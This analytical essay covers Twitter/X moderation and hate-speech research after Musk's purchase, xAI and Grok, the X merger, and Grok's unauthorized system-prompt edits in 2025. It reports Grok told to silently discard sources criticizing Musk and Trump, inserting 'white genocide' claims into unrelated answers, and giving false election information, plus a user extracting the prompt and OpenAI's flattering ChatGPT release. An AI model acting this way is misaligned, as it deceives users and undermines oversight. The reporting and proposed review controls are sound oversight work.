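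They also argue against permanent bans. Musk said that banning Trump had "alienated a large part of the country" without depriving him of a voice, and that such bans undermined trust in Twitter. Permanently banning a leading politician also affects users who never broke a rule, because they can no longer read and answer him there. On this view, the amnesty corrected years of excessive punishment, and treating thousands of people alike was fairer than reviewing only the famous ones.

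The last part of the defense is accountability. Somebody always has the final say, and Platformer, a critic of Musk, acknowledged that Mark Zuckerberg had often intervened in hard moderation decisions at Facebook. When Musk decided something in public, everyone knew whom to blame, and pressure worked quickly. Most of the journalists were back within days and the ban on links lasted about a day, while Trump had waited 22 months to be reinstated. On March 31, 2023, Musk also published parts of the code that ranks posts. Robison (2023) noted that many internet companies treat such code almost as a state secret. Programmers soon found a label in it that marked posts by Musk. Twitter said that it used the label only for statistics, and removed it.

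The claim of political bias is the hardest to assess. Disclosures about internal arguments can show that staff were inconsistent or leaned one way, but NPR's reporters thought the Twitter Files mostly revealed messy debates over difficult subjects. Counting suspensions on each side would not settle the question, because one side may have broken the rules more often. The charge that Twitter was opaque is better founded, since even Yoel Roth described decision-making at the old Twitter as poor.

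The earlier system's faults justified replacing it with a better one, but Musk's was not clearly better. After the journalists' suspensions, Weiss wrote that the new regime seemed to have "the same problem" and that she opposed it in both cases, Newser reported. The argument from openness also applies to only some of the decisions. Twitter dropped the COVID-19 rule without an announcement, and the public learned about the multiplier from a leak. Musk acted openly in the jet case, but knowing who had made the decision did not help Rupar find out which rule he had broken. Rupar said the terms of service depended on Musk's mood each day.

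The main groups that could hold Musk to account were advertisers, regulators and the press. Users could vote only when he chose to poll them, and he worded the questions. In December 2022 he asked them whether he should step down as head of Twitter, and 57.5 percent said yes. He gave up the title of chief executive the following June but kept control of the company and its product, and he announced the July reinstatement himself.

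## What happened to hate speech and enforcement on the platform

Hateful posts on Twitter increased after the sale, and the company became slower to respond to reports of them. It is much less clear whether users saw more of them, or how much of the increase came from Musk's decisions.

### Response times and missing tools

Australia's regulator, eSafety, asked X how quickly it had responded to users' reports of hateful conduct before and after the sale. According to eSafety, the median response time rose by 20 percent for public posts and 75 percent for direct messages, and users waited up to 28 hours. The delay matters more for direct messages because Twitter relied entirely on users' reports to find hateful ones.

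The staff cuts are the obvious explanation for the slower responses, but more reports would also have slowed them, and there was probably more to report.

X also told the regulator that, as of May 2023, it had no tools designed to detect pile-ons, in which many accounts attack one person at once. It said it ran no tests on its recommendation software to reduce the risk of amplifying hateful conduct. It also said it did not block links to websites dedicated to harmful content, although it had blocked links to Mastodon in December 2022. Twitter may have lacked the same tools before the sale, so these answers are evidence of gaps but only weak evidence of a decline.

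### How much hate speech the company removed

Enforcement may have been poor even before Musk bought Twitter. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 of the 375 million public tweets posted on September 21, 2022, five weeks before the sale. Three trained native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct. Five months later, 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had removed hateful tweets only slightly more often than other tweets, and it treated violent hate no more strictly than other hate. Its removal rate for scams was 29 percentage points higher than for neutral tweets.

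Users had probably deleted some of the missing tweets themselves. Suspensions, which only the company can impose, accounted for 8.6 percent of the hateful tweets.

The five months also include the sale. The old management had about five weeks to act on these tweets and Musk's had nearly four months, during which the amnesty may have restored some of them. The 80 percent therefore doesn't measure either management's enforcement alone. Tonneau and colleagues cite an estimate from before the sale that Twitter had removed 3.6 percent of hateful English-language tweets a month after they were posted in 2020.

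Tonneau and colleagues also simulated what moderators could achieve if software ranked tweets for them to review. The software could not reliably separate hate speech from ordinary rudeness, but it ranked tweets well enough that about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2 percent. The moderators the company had reported having could prevent about 25 percent of users' exposure to hate speech by working down from the top, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80 percent in English would cost roughly 1.3 percent of the company's annual revenue. On these estimates, a platform that leaves most hate speech online is mainly saving money, and Twitter was already doing that before Musk's cuts.

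After the sale, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that later counted sexualized images made with Grok, tested how Twitter responded to reports of posts. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) summarizes the results. In June 2023 the center reported posts by 100 users, and four days later Twitter had not acted on 99 percent of the posts. That September the center reported 300 more, including Holocaust denial, and 86 percent were still up after a week. The center chose the posts itself, so its percentages are not comparable with those from a representative sample.

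Suspensions for hateful conduct fell 98 percent, from 104,565 accounts in the first half of 2022 to 2,326 in the second half of 2024, according to the company's transparency reports. This was partly because X changed the penalty. It now preferred to leave a hateful post up and show it to fewer people, a policy it called "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach." The company kept most of its definition of hateful conduct, though in April 2023 it dropped the rule against deliberately calling transgender people by their former names or the wrong gender.

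### The rise in hateful posts

Researchers made the first measurements within weeks of the purchase. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz et al., 2023) tracked users who posted hateful tweets in October and November 2022. The proportion of hate speech in their tweets quadrupled immediately after the purchase, then fell, but mostly stayed above the previous month's peak.

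*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the increase lasted by extending the measurement to cover January 2022 to June 9, 2023, a period that includes all of Musk's time as chief executive. The researchers collected English-language posts containing at least one slur from a list, in five random five-minute windows per day. Because people also quote slurs to condemn them or use them about themselves, the researchers kept only posts that scored high on Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. They also dropped sexually explicit posts. When they read random samples of 100 posts, 44 were clearly harmful before this filtering and 91 after it. For comparison, they collected ordinary posts containing the words "thing," "any" or "tell."

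The estimated weekly number of hateful posts rose about 50 percent, from 2,179 before Musk's purchase to 3,246 after it, while ordinary posts increased by 8 percent. Hateful posts peaked during a week in April 2023, when the beer brand Bud Light faced a boycott over an advertisement with a transgender influencer. Excluding that week, the increase was still 44 percent. Posts with a transphobic slur rose most, from about 115 a week to 418. Racist posts rose by 42 percent and homophobic ones by about 30 percent.

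These estimates come from a small sample of about 3,000 hateful posts and cover only a narrow part of the problem. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that users of eight languages posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in September 2022, while 2,179 a week is about 300 a day. The difference in languages can't explain a gap that large. A search for slurs evidently misses most hateful posts, and those posts could have followed a different trend. One check on this is a study, described by Stray, that used software trained to recognize antisemitism. It also found an increase, which lasted at least until February 2023.

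Hickey and colleagues do not claim that Musk's policies caused the rise. Their before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the sale from those of other changes at the time, including the US midterm elections. Hateful posts also began to increase shortly before Musk took over, perhaps because users expected looser rules. Taking the same measurements on another platform would have helped account for elections and boycotts, which affect all platforms. Even then, the layoffs, the amnesty and the rule changes came so close together that it would be hard to tell which of them mattered.

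The policy change affecting anti-vaccine posts has a more precise date. Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 rule on November 23, 2022, and *Auditing the impact of social media’s policy shift on anti-vaccine discourse* compared tweets from the week before and the week after. The study used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to classify each tweet's stance on vaccines. The odds that a tweet was anti-vaccine rose by 60 percent. Much of the increase came from retweets, but users also wrote more new anti-vaccine posts. The rise was too sudden to be explained by a slow shift in opinion, but reinstatements might explain it, because Twitter began readmitting suspended users at about the same time.

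Musk had also promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying." Hickey and colleagues looked for groups of accounts that used identical strings of hashtags, reposted the same material or posted at nearly the same times. Each method found roughly 4,000 such accounts among 3.1 million, though the methods make mistakes (one flagged the National Basketball Association's account). The accounts' activity did not change significantly after the purchase.

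### Posts, views and X's own figures

Musk's evidence measured views of hate speech. On November 23, 2022, he posted a chart and wrote that these views were a third below their level before the spike. On December 2 he reported a further decline and promised weekly figures. Stray found only one later chart, from March 2023. The company never published its method or its definition of hate speech.

Musk and the researchers could both be right. The following numbers are invented, except that the changes in posts and in views match the two sides' claims:

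| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts per week | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Views per hateful post | 90 | 40 |
| Total views of hateful posts | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Views of all posts | 100 million | 100 million |
| Hateful posts' share of all views | 0.09% | 0.06% |

Hateful posts increase by half while views of them fall by a third, so the average hateful post gets less than half as many views as before.

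Twitter gave its internal list of more than 300 slurs to Sprinklr, an analytics firm, which found that toxic posts containing those words received a third as many views as non-toxic ones in January and February 2023. Stray considers this apparently direct evidence that the policy worked. That seems too generous, because Sprinklr had no figure from before the policy, and hateful posts were already less popular than others. In data from Hickey and colleagues, hateful posts averaged 2.4 likes before the purchase, against 9.3 for ordinary posts. The gap hardly changed afterward, when the averages were 2.7 and 10.0.

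In July 2023 X also reported that the more than 700,000 posts it had labeled as hateful reached 81 percent fewer people than "healthy" posts. But at the rate that Tonneau and colleagues estimated for September 2022, users would write 700,000 hateful posts in about three days, and limiting the reach of labeled posts does little about the rest.

Likes are the best substitute outsiders have for view counts, and they are evidence against Musk's claim. Total weekly likes on hateful posts rose by 70 percent. Likes on ordinary posts rose much less, but the paper is inconsistent about the amount. Its introduction gives 4 percent, its results section gives 24 percent, and the averages in that section imply 32 percent.

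However, likes and views can diverge. If X showed a hateful post only to its author's followers, the remaining readers would probably be more sympathetic and more likely to like it. But for both the views in the table and the likes that Hickey and colleagues measured to be right, readers would have to like hateful posts about two and a half times as often per view as before, which is possible but seems unlikely. The periods also differ, since Musk's charts end before the April 2023 spike.

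Determining whether users' exposure to hate speech changed after Musk bought Twitter would require view counts from before and after the purchase. X could draw a random sample of views from mid-2022 and from each later year, and let outside reviewers apply one definition of hate speech to the posts viewed. The sample should also record which posts the platform had demoted. Twitter did not display view counts publicly until after the purchase, so only the company can supply the earlier data.

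### The suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023. It accused the center of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, improperly accessing data and using posts selectively, according to The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X also claimed breach of contract, because its terms of service prohibit scraping, the automated collection of public posts. X said the research had cost it millions of dollars in advertising, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The institute filed briefs supporting the center.

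Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case on March 25, 2024, under a California law that lets defendants quickly end suits over statements on matters of public interest. He wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech." He also noted that X had filed a similar suit against another critic, the watchdog group Media Matters.

X appealed the following month, arguing that its claims concerned unlawful scraping rather than the center's reports, and that the center was engaged in activism, not newsgathering, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. A platform has a legitimate interest in limiting scraping, which can expose users' data, but X wanted compensation for lost advertising, and advertisers left because of what the reports said, regardless of how the center had collected the posts.

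The appeals court heard the case on September 30, 2026. One judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court had not ruled by early December.

### Why later years are harder to measure

Both large studies of hate speech depended on access that researchers have since lost. Twitter used to let academics collect posts in bulk, but it cut off Hickey and colleagues partway through their study, so their sample of ordinary posts covers 25 minutes a day for most of 2022 and only five minutes a day in 2023. Tonneau and colleagues had a complete day of tweets from before the sale. Without a matching day from 2024 or 2025, nobody can say whether X now leaves more than 80 percent of hateful posts online.

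Researchers can still buy data that include view counts, but Stray puts the starting price at $42,000 a month. The European Commission found that X had failed to give researchers the access that EU law requires, and fined it €120 million for this and two other violations.

X has also fought state laws that require platforms to disclose how they moderate hate speech. According to the press-freedom group RCFP, a federal appeals court blocked California from enforcing its version in September 2024 because parts of it violated the First Amendment. On August 26, 2026, a judge dismissed X's challenge to a similar law in New York, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X challenging New York hate speech* (2026). Such disclosures could show outsiders how X looks for hate speech, but they would not necessarily show how often users see it.

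## The founding of xAI and its merger with X, 2023 to March 2025

In early 2023, Musk was founding a company that would train a chatbot on Twitter posts, while Twitter was ending researchers' bulk access to them. He registered the company, X.AI Corp., in Nevada in March and was its only director, according to 21st Century Chronicle. That month he also signed a public call for a six-month pause in some AI development.

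### Why Musk founded xAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2015, but left its board a few years later and became a critic. He described xAI as a safer alternative, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). In April 2023 he told Fox News that he was working on "TruthGPT," a rival to ChatGPT that would seek "maximum truth," The Decoder (2023) reported.

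xAI introduced itself in July 2023 with a live audio discussion on Twitter. Its goal was to safely develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn or understand the tasks humans can. McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*, counted 12 early staff including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind. One of them, Kyle Kosic, had come from OpenAI and thought the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities." That is an argument for having one more competitor, whatever the competitor believes about truth.

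The new company was legally separate from X Corp. but planned to work closely with Twitter and Tesla, CMSWire reported.

### The argument that truth-seeking makes AI safe

Musk theorized that a "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking" AI would favor humanity's survival because humanity is "much more interesting than not." He preferred this to programming morality into a model, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He also feared that a model taught one set of values could flip to the opposite set. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes these remarks at length. According to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, Musk has also argued that political correctness in AI could be "deadly" because it keeps a model from the truth.

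Musk was making two arguments, and either could be right without the other. His argument about curiosity concerns a future superintelligence that could decide whether people survive, while his argument about political correctness also applies to how a chatbot answers questions today.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, sympathized with Musk's worry about imposing one group's morality but thought his plan to make AI safe by making it curious would fail. He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer as a control group, or lose interest in people once it had learned enough.

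Alexander also doubted that anyone could build such an AI. Developers train a model by rewarding behavior that looks curious, but many goals can produce that behavior. A model might learn to value complexity, for example, and random noise is more complex than people are. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, likewise objects that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI. Alexander wrote that if the plan went wrong, an AI trained to follow orders would stop when told to, while one trained only to be curious might not.

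Alexander found little evidence for the flip that Musk feared. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and when he asked it to name good things about Hitler, it refused.

A more practical objection, which applies to existing chatbots, is that truth is a standard for what a model should assert and doesn't settle what it should refuse to do. A recipe for a nerve agent can be accurate, as can a stranger's home address. Musk had already run into this problem at Twitter, when he suspended an account for posting accurate data about his plane. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines truth seeking as "the active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality," which covers how a model should form beliefs but not which true information it should withhold.

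Truthfulness is still worth having, since developers can supervise a model more easily if it doesn't mislead them. xAI also did not rely on truthfulness alone. *Announcing Grok* (2023) promised work on safeguards against "catastrophic forms of malicious use" and said xAI wanted to empower users "subject to the law." But xAI had announced no rule for the large amount of harmful material that is neither catastrophic nor illegal.

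### Grok's launch and its use of X posts

xAI announced Grok on November 3, 2023, after what it described as two months of training. It had modeled the chatbot on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a comic science-fiction series, and given it "a rebellious streak." Grok would also answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems." The announcement gave results for mathematics, programming and general knowledge. On one multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Grok scored 73 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. The announcement gave no results for what Grok would refuse.

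Musk promoted Grok's sarcastic manner himself by sharing its reply to a request for a cocaine recipe, which began with mock eagerness and the line "I'm totally going to help you with that," according to Fortune (2023). The reply shows that a chatbot can be rude without being permissive. Promising to answer questions that other systems reject is more concerning, because some of those rejections exist for good reasons.

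Access to X was Grok's main selling point. Musk called its live access to posts "a massive advantage over other models," and xAI also trained Grok partly on X posts, according to PolitiFact. In April 2023, Musk had accused Microsoft of training AI "illegally using Twitter data" and threatened to sue. By then, Twitter was charging businesses for large-scale access to posts. Outsiders cannot tell what xAI paid for that access, if anything, because SpaceX's accounts leave out past transactions between X and xAI.

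The Conversation warned around the time of the launch that Grok could absorb the biases in X's content, and that live access to posts could mean much less filtering. A developer can clean a fixed collection of text before training on it, but Grok can read a new post before anyone can check it. The quality of Grok's sources therefore depended partly on moderation at X, which had lost most of its safety engineers.

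Musk's allies complained early on that Grok leaned left. When Jordan Peterson, whose Twitter account Musk had reinstated, objected that Grok gave "woke" answers, Musk said this was because Grok was trained on an internet "overrun with woke nonsense," TechCentral reported.

### False ballot deadlines and fake candidate images, 2024

President Biden withdrew from the US presidential race on July 21, 2024. Within hours, people were sharing a Grok answer that falsely said the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas. All nine still allowed changes to the candidates. The error implied that the Democrats could not replace Biden on those ballots.

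Only paying subscribers could use Grok, but copies of the answer reached millions of people on several social networks. Grok repeated the claim until July 31. On August 5, the chief election officials of five of the nine states complained to Musk in a letter published by the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024). They asked him to have Grok send users with election questions to CanIVote.org, their national association's site, as ChatGPT already did.

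By August 26, Grok was directing users to Vote.gov in a notice above its answers to election questions. The officials had requested a different site, but they called both trustworthy and thanked X for the change (Fernando, 2024, *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot*). X had corrected the false claim before the letter, so the letter probably led only to the notice.

The notice sensibly offered subscribers a reliable source, but it did not stop Grok from making another mistake, and someone who saw only a copied answer might never see the notice. The episode also exposed a weakness in Musk's idea of truth-seeking AI. A false deadline fails that standard, but the goal of seeking truth would not have given Grok the right date. OpenAI had taken a simpler precaution by deciding in advance that voters should get such information from election officials.

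Grok could also generate images by then, and users were flooding X with fake pictures of candidates, including Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. The election notice did not address these pictures. According to David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee quoted in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin), most technology companies had avoided letting users make realistic pictures of real people.

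A blanket ban on images of real people would block a lot of harmless satire. But truth-seeking is almost no help in deciding which images to allow, because a request for a picture has no true answer. The developer has to decide which real people users may depict, doing what, and how realistically. xAI set few such limits in 2024, and its later image tools would cause far more harm to people who were not running for office.

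### Political instructions to AI tutors

Hundreds of AI tutors eventually rated Grok's answers. A Business Insider investigation, summarized by CBS News, found that xAI told them to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture." The onboarding documents also said that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias" or claim that both sides of a debate had merit when they did not. According to Built In, which also cited Business Insider, xAI told reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

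The rules against false balance and against imposing opinions are good, at least on paper, but combining them with a list of errors that reportedly came from one side of politics is a problem. Suppose one in ten of a model's political answers leans unfairly left and one in ten leans unfairly right. If tutors look mainly for the left-leaning ones, they will mark down more of those, and the model will drift right even if every correction is fair.

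xAI could answer that the starting point was not balanced. If Musk was right about the internet, a model trained on it would begin with a left-wing slant, and correcting mostly in one direction would bring it closer to the middle. That is possible, but the instructions can't show it. Someone would have to put the same political questions to Grok before and after the tutors' ratings and have people of differing views judge the answers.

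Either way, the instructions undercut Musk's case against programming morality. His question about whose morality to use also applied to xAI, where someone had to decide which political ideas counted as suspect and which debates had only one reasonable side. The reported documents suggest that xAI's managers made those decisions.

### The terms of the merger

On March 28, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had bought X in an all-stock deal. He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt), according to Fortune (2025). At those values, X's shareholders would own about 29 percent of the combined company. Entrepreneur's *'Futures Are Intertwined'*, citing Bloomberg, gave the combined company's name as XAI Holdings.

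The merger valued X, including its debt, at slightly more than the $44 billion Musk had paid for it in 2022. That price is weak evidence of what X was worth, because Musk held most of the votes in both companies and so no independent buyer had negotiated it. ABC News' *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion* pointed out that neither company had to publish its finances.

Musk's stated reason for the merger was to "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent" of the two companies. He wanted to join xAI's technology to X's audience, which he put at more than 600 million active users. SpaceX later reported about 520 million monthly users for X and Grok together at the end of 2025, though the two counts may define a user differently.

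The merger also had a financial reason. IFR, a financial news service, wrote that the deal ended years of concern about X's debts and let X's investors swap their shares for a stake in a fast-growing startup. This probably explains the timing better than access to data does, because Grok had already been reading X posts for more than a year. KSL's *Musk's xAI buys Musk's X social media platform for $33B* did suggest, however, that the deal could make training easier.

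### What the two companies shared before and after

Much of the integration that Musk announced in March 2025 already existed. In November 2023 he said that xAI would be built into X, according to DW's *Musk to integrate xAI startup with social media platform X*, and he offered Grok as part of the platform's $16-a-month subscription.

| | Before March 28, 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Separate companies, with Musk holding most votes in each | X a subsidiary of xAI, with Musk still holding most votes |
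| Data | X posts used to train Grok and searched live | The same uses, now within one group |
| Code | Enough joint engineering to run Grok inside X | Continued integration; source code not on Musk's list of things to combine |
| Staff | Separate employers | One parent company, but unclear contacts between safety teams |
| Decisions | Musk in control of both; X the company that answered for Grok in public | Musk in control of both, with xAI formally above X |

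The decisions row helps explain the officials' 2024 letter, because the two companies already looked like one from outside. The officials addressed their complaint about xAI's chatbot to X Corp., and they thanked X when the chatbot changed.

The merger removed a possible check on Grok. As a separate company, X could have demanded safety tests before carrying the chatbot, or dropped it after a bad failure, as it might have done with any other supplier. Musk's control of both companies had always made this unlikely. The merger also made X's other investors part-owners of Grok, which gave them less reason to want X to act independently of xAI. xAI became responsible for the rules on the platform where its own chatbot posted.

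X's safety staff seem to have gained little from the company's closer relationship with xAI. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that in 2025, as Grok added tools that made it easy to sexualize photographs of real people, safety teams at X had trouble working out which xAI team to contact.

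## The unauthorized changes to Grok's instructions, February and May 2025

Responsibility inside xAI was also unclear, even for Grok's own instructions. According to xAI, someone changed the live system prompt without the company's approval in February 2025, before the merger with X, and again in May, after it. Users noticed both changes before the company commented on them. The first protected Musk's reputation, and the second concerned South Africa, where he was born.

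### February: sources that Grok had to ignore

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and some of its first answers embarrassed the company. Users shared screenshots in which it said that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, who ran engineering at xAI, called this a "really terrible and bad failure." According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI quickly added a line to the prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on death penalty cases, and left the cause for later. Staff were evidently patching the live prompt in a hurry that week.

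Grok had also been naming Musk when users asked who spread the most misinformation on X. *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk “Spread Misinformation”* (Jackson, 2025) described a user who asked Grok a similar question and asked it to print all its instructions. In an archived conversation cited by Euronews (2025), Grok replied that it lacked the data to name anyone definitively, but that Musk was "a notable contender." It also revealed an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. Reason (2025) reported that the instruction was visible in Grok's chain of thought, the reasoning it can display alongside an answer.

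On February 23 a user posted the line on X and pointed out that it came from the part of the prompt about search results (Latin Times, 2025). Grok could still search the web and X, but it was supposed to discard any results that criticized the two men in this way. Its answer would look researched, and a reader would have no sign that anything was missing. The instruction did not change what the model had learned in training, which is probably why Grok still called Musk a contender.

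Babuschkin confirmed the change the same day. He wrote that an employee had thought it would help and that xAI had reversed it as soon as users objected. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes posts in which he added that "Elon was not involved at any point" and that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet." Euronews checked and found that Grok was naming Musk again.

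The employee's previous job explains very little. Someone still learning the company's culture had put a political instruction into a public product, and no software had stopped them. Babuschkin told a user he wished the person had talked to him or asked for confirmation first, which makes asking sound optional. The Decoder reported a slightly different version, in which xAI's reviewers missed the line before a larger update went live. xAI did not say whether the change didn't require a review or whether someone reviewed it badly.

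Babuschkin nevertheless said that "the system is working as it should," because xAI left its prompts open for users to find. He had a point, since a better-hidden prompt might have kept the instruction secret for months. But this system depended on people outside xAI finding the fault after release. The same prompt also included another instruction never to display the prompt, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep it from slipping into answers by accident.

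### May: one instruction in every answer

On May 13, 2025, Musk shared a video of white crosses along a South African road. The user who posted it had written that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When other users asked Grok whether this was true, it answered that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. At about 3:15 the next morning, Pacific time, someone changed the @grok account's prompt.

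Later that day a user asked Grok how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok said twice since 2020. Then, although the user had not mentioned South Africa, it added a paragraph that began "Regarding 'white genocide' in South Africa, some claim it's real," and said that courts and experts blamed ordinary crime. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reprinted the reply.

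Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated answers because the system prompt comes before every question. Most standing instructions apply only in certain circumstances, such as when a user asks about an election. If an instruction about South Africa has no such condition, or the model fails to apply it, the model treats the topic as relevant to every question. Grok therefore answered the question about HBO and then discussed South Africa, and it did the same with the questions about baseball salaries and a wrestling match.

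Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok with a photo from a dog show and the words "is this true?" Grok's reply began with the claim of white genocide. Chatbots normally vary their answers, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and made it appear far more often than intended, Newsday reported. Two computer scientists who talked to 404 Media also suspected the system prompt. Platformer summarized their reasoning, which was that the system prompt is the obvious tool for someone who wants to change a chatbot very quickly and doesn't care what else the change affects.

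The exact wording of the May instruction is unknown. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that Grok wrote that its prompt had told it to "accept the narrative" as real and to reflect this view even in unrelated answers. Such an instruction would explain why the topic kept appearing, but it fits what Grok wrote less well, because its HBO reply expressed skepticism of both sides. Engadget reported that Grok answered no when CNBC asked whether it had been programmed to promote "white genocide." A chatbot can reproduce instructions in its current prompt fairly well, but once an operator has deleted them, it can only generate a plausible account of them. The wording of the February instruction is much better established because Babuschkin confirmed it.

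### Doubts about the Holocaust death toll

On May 15, the day after the change, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok gave the accepted figure of about six million but said it was skeptical, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives," according to The Independent (2025). Grok also condemned the genocide. Extensive historical evidence supports the figure, and Holocaust deniers often cast doubt on it.

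*Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI attributed this answer to the same unauthorized change, but the attribution seems to have come only from the chatbot. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) quotes a reply in which Grok told a user that the May 14 change had led it to question mainstream narratives, and that its skepticism "was corrected by May 15." xAI operates the account, but its employees do not write the replies. On May 19, The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that the company had not clarified whether the answer and the change were connected.

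The unauthorized change to Grok's prompt may well have caused both the South Africa replies and the Holocaust answer, but the timing casts doubt on this. The South Africa replies had stopped within hours on Wednesday, and the Holocaust answer came on Thursday. If xAI had already restored the old prompt by then, the change could not have caused that answer.

The approved prompt is another possible cause. The version xAI published that Thursday described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority. A model could easily apply that skepticism to historians' work. If so, the fault lay in an instruction xAI had chosen, and a stricter approval process would not have caught it. The Decoder found that by May 21 Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources.

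### xAI's three promises

xAI posted its explanation late on May 15, nearly two days after the change. The full text is in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. It describes an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic," contrary to xAI's policies and values. It also admits that the existing code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented." The company made three promises:

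- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review and comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

Only the added checks could stop a bad instruction before it reached users. Publication and monitoring help people notice it afterward, which is useful because the South Africa replies ran for hours. Platformer called the monitoring team a rare investment by Musk in trust and safety, "assuming xAI actually follows through." In its statement, xAI did not give the team's size or say whether its members could reverse a prompt change themselves.

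### What a working control requires

Almost nobody should be able to edit the file that the servers load. Engineers propose a new version, and a release program installs it once the conditions are met. If engineers can also edit the live file directly, they can skip review. There has to be an emergency route for stopping harmful answers, but it can still require two people.

The release program should then block any change until someone other than the change's author has approved it. The approver also has to be able to say no, because a junior colleague's approval gives little protection when the change comes from the owner or from an engineer who says the owner wants it.

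A log should record the exact text, author, approver and time of each change, and the people who make the changes should not be able to alter it. xAI must have had some record of this kind, because it could date the May change to about 3:15 a.m. It may therefore have known which employee's account was used, unless the account was shared.

Finally, the company should automatically test each new prompt before release by running it on a fixed set of ordinary questions and comparing the answers with those from the previous prompt. This would have easily caught the May change. VentureBeat described Grok raising South Africa in nearly every thread. Even if only half of the replies had mentioned it, a test with ten unrelated questions would have missed the problem only about once in 1,000 attempts.

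Rarer faults are much harder to catch. If an instruction affects one answer in 1,000, a set of 200 questions has about an 18 percent chance of revealing it. The February instruction would have passed any test without a question about misinformation on X, but that was an obvious question to include because users kept asking it that week.

Good test results can also mislead. In spring 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users excessively. It had done well in automatic tests and a small group of trial users had liked it, but some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the numbers over those testers. Someone has to read a sample of the answers and have the authority to stop a release.

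### The public repository up to late 2026

Outsiders cannot see who has access to Grok's prompts, who approves changes or who is on the monitoring team. The only promise they can check is the public GitHub repository of prompt files, which initially made Grok more transparent. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), by November 2025 the repository held prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the feature that explains posts on X and the @grok account, as well as the text that xAI adds when other companies' software uses its models. Of the other developers the institute compared, only Anthropic published its chatbot's prompts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems.

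The institute's list does not include prompts for Grok's image tools or characters. The prompts in the repository also did not always match the ones Grok was using, as the sentence missing from it in July 2025 had shown. That same month, xAI did publish its corrections to Grok 4's prompts, and Willison (2025) could link to the individual edits.

The gaps probably arose because xAI copied the files over by hand. Willison, a programmer, called that process "clearly not adequate for the job" in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* and recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, compared the repository to Twitter's published ranking code, which the commenter also considered a partial copy that the company did not keep up to date.

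| Date | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| May 15, 2025 | The first prompts are on GitHub |
| Late October 2025 | The latest update is from September 2; outsiders' 46 comments and 25 proposed edits are still open |
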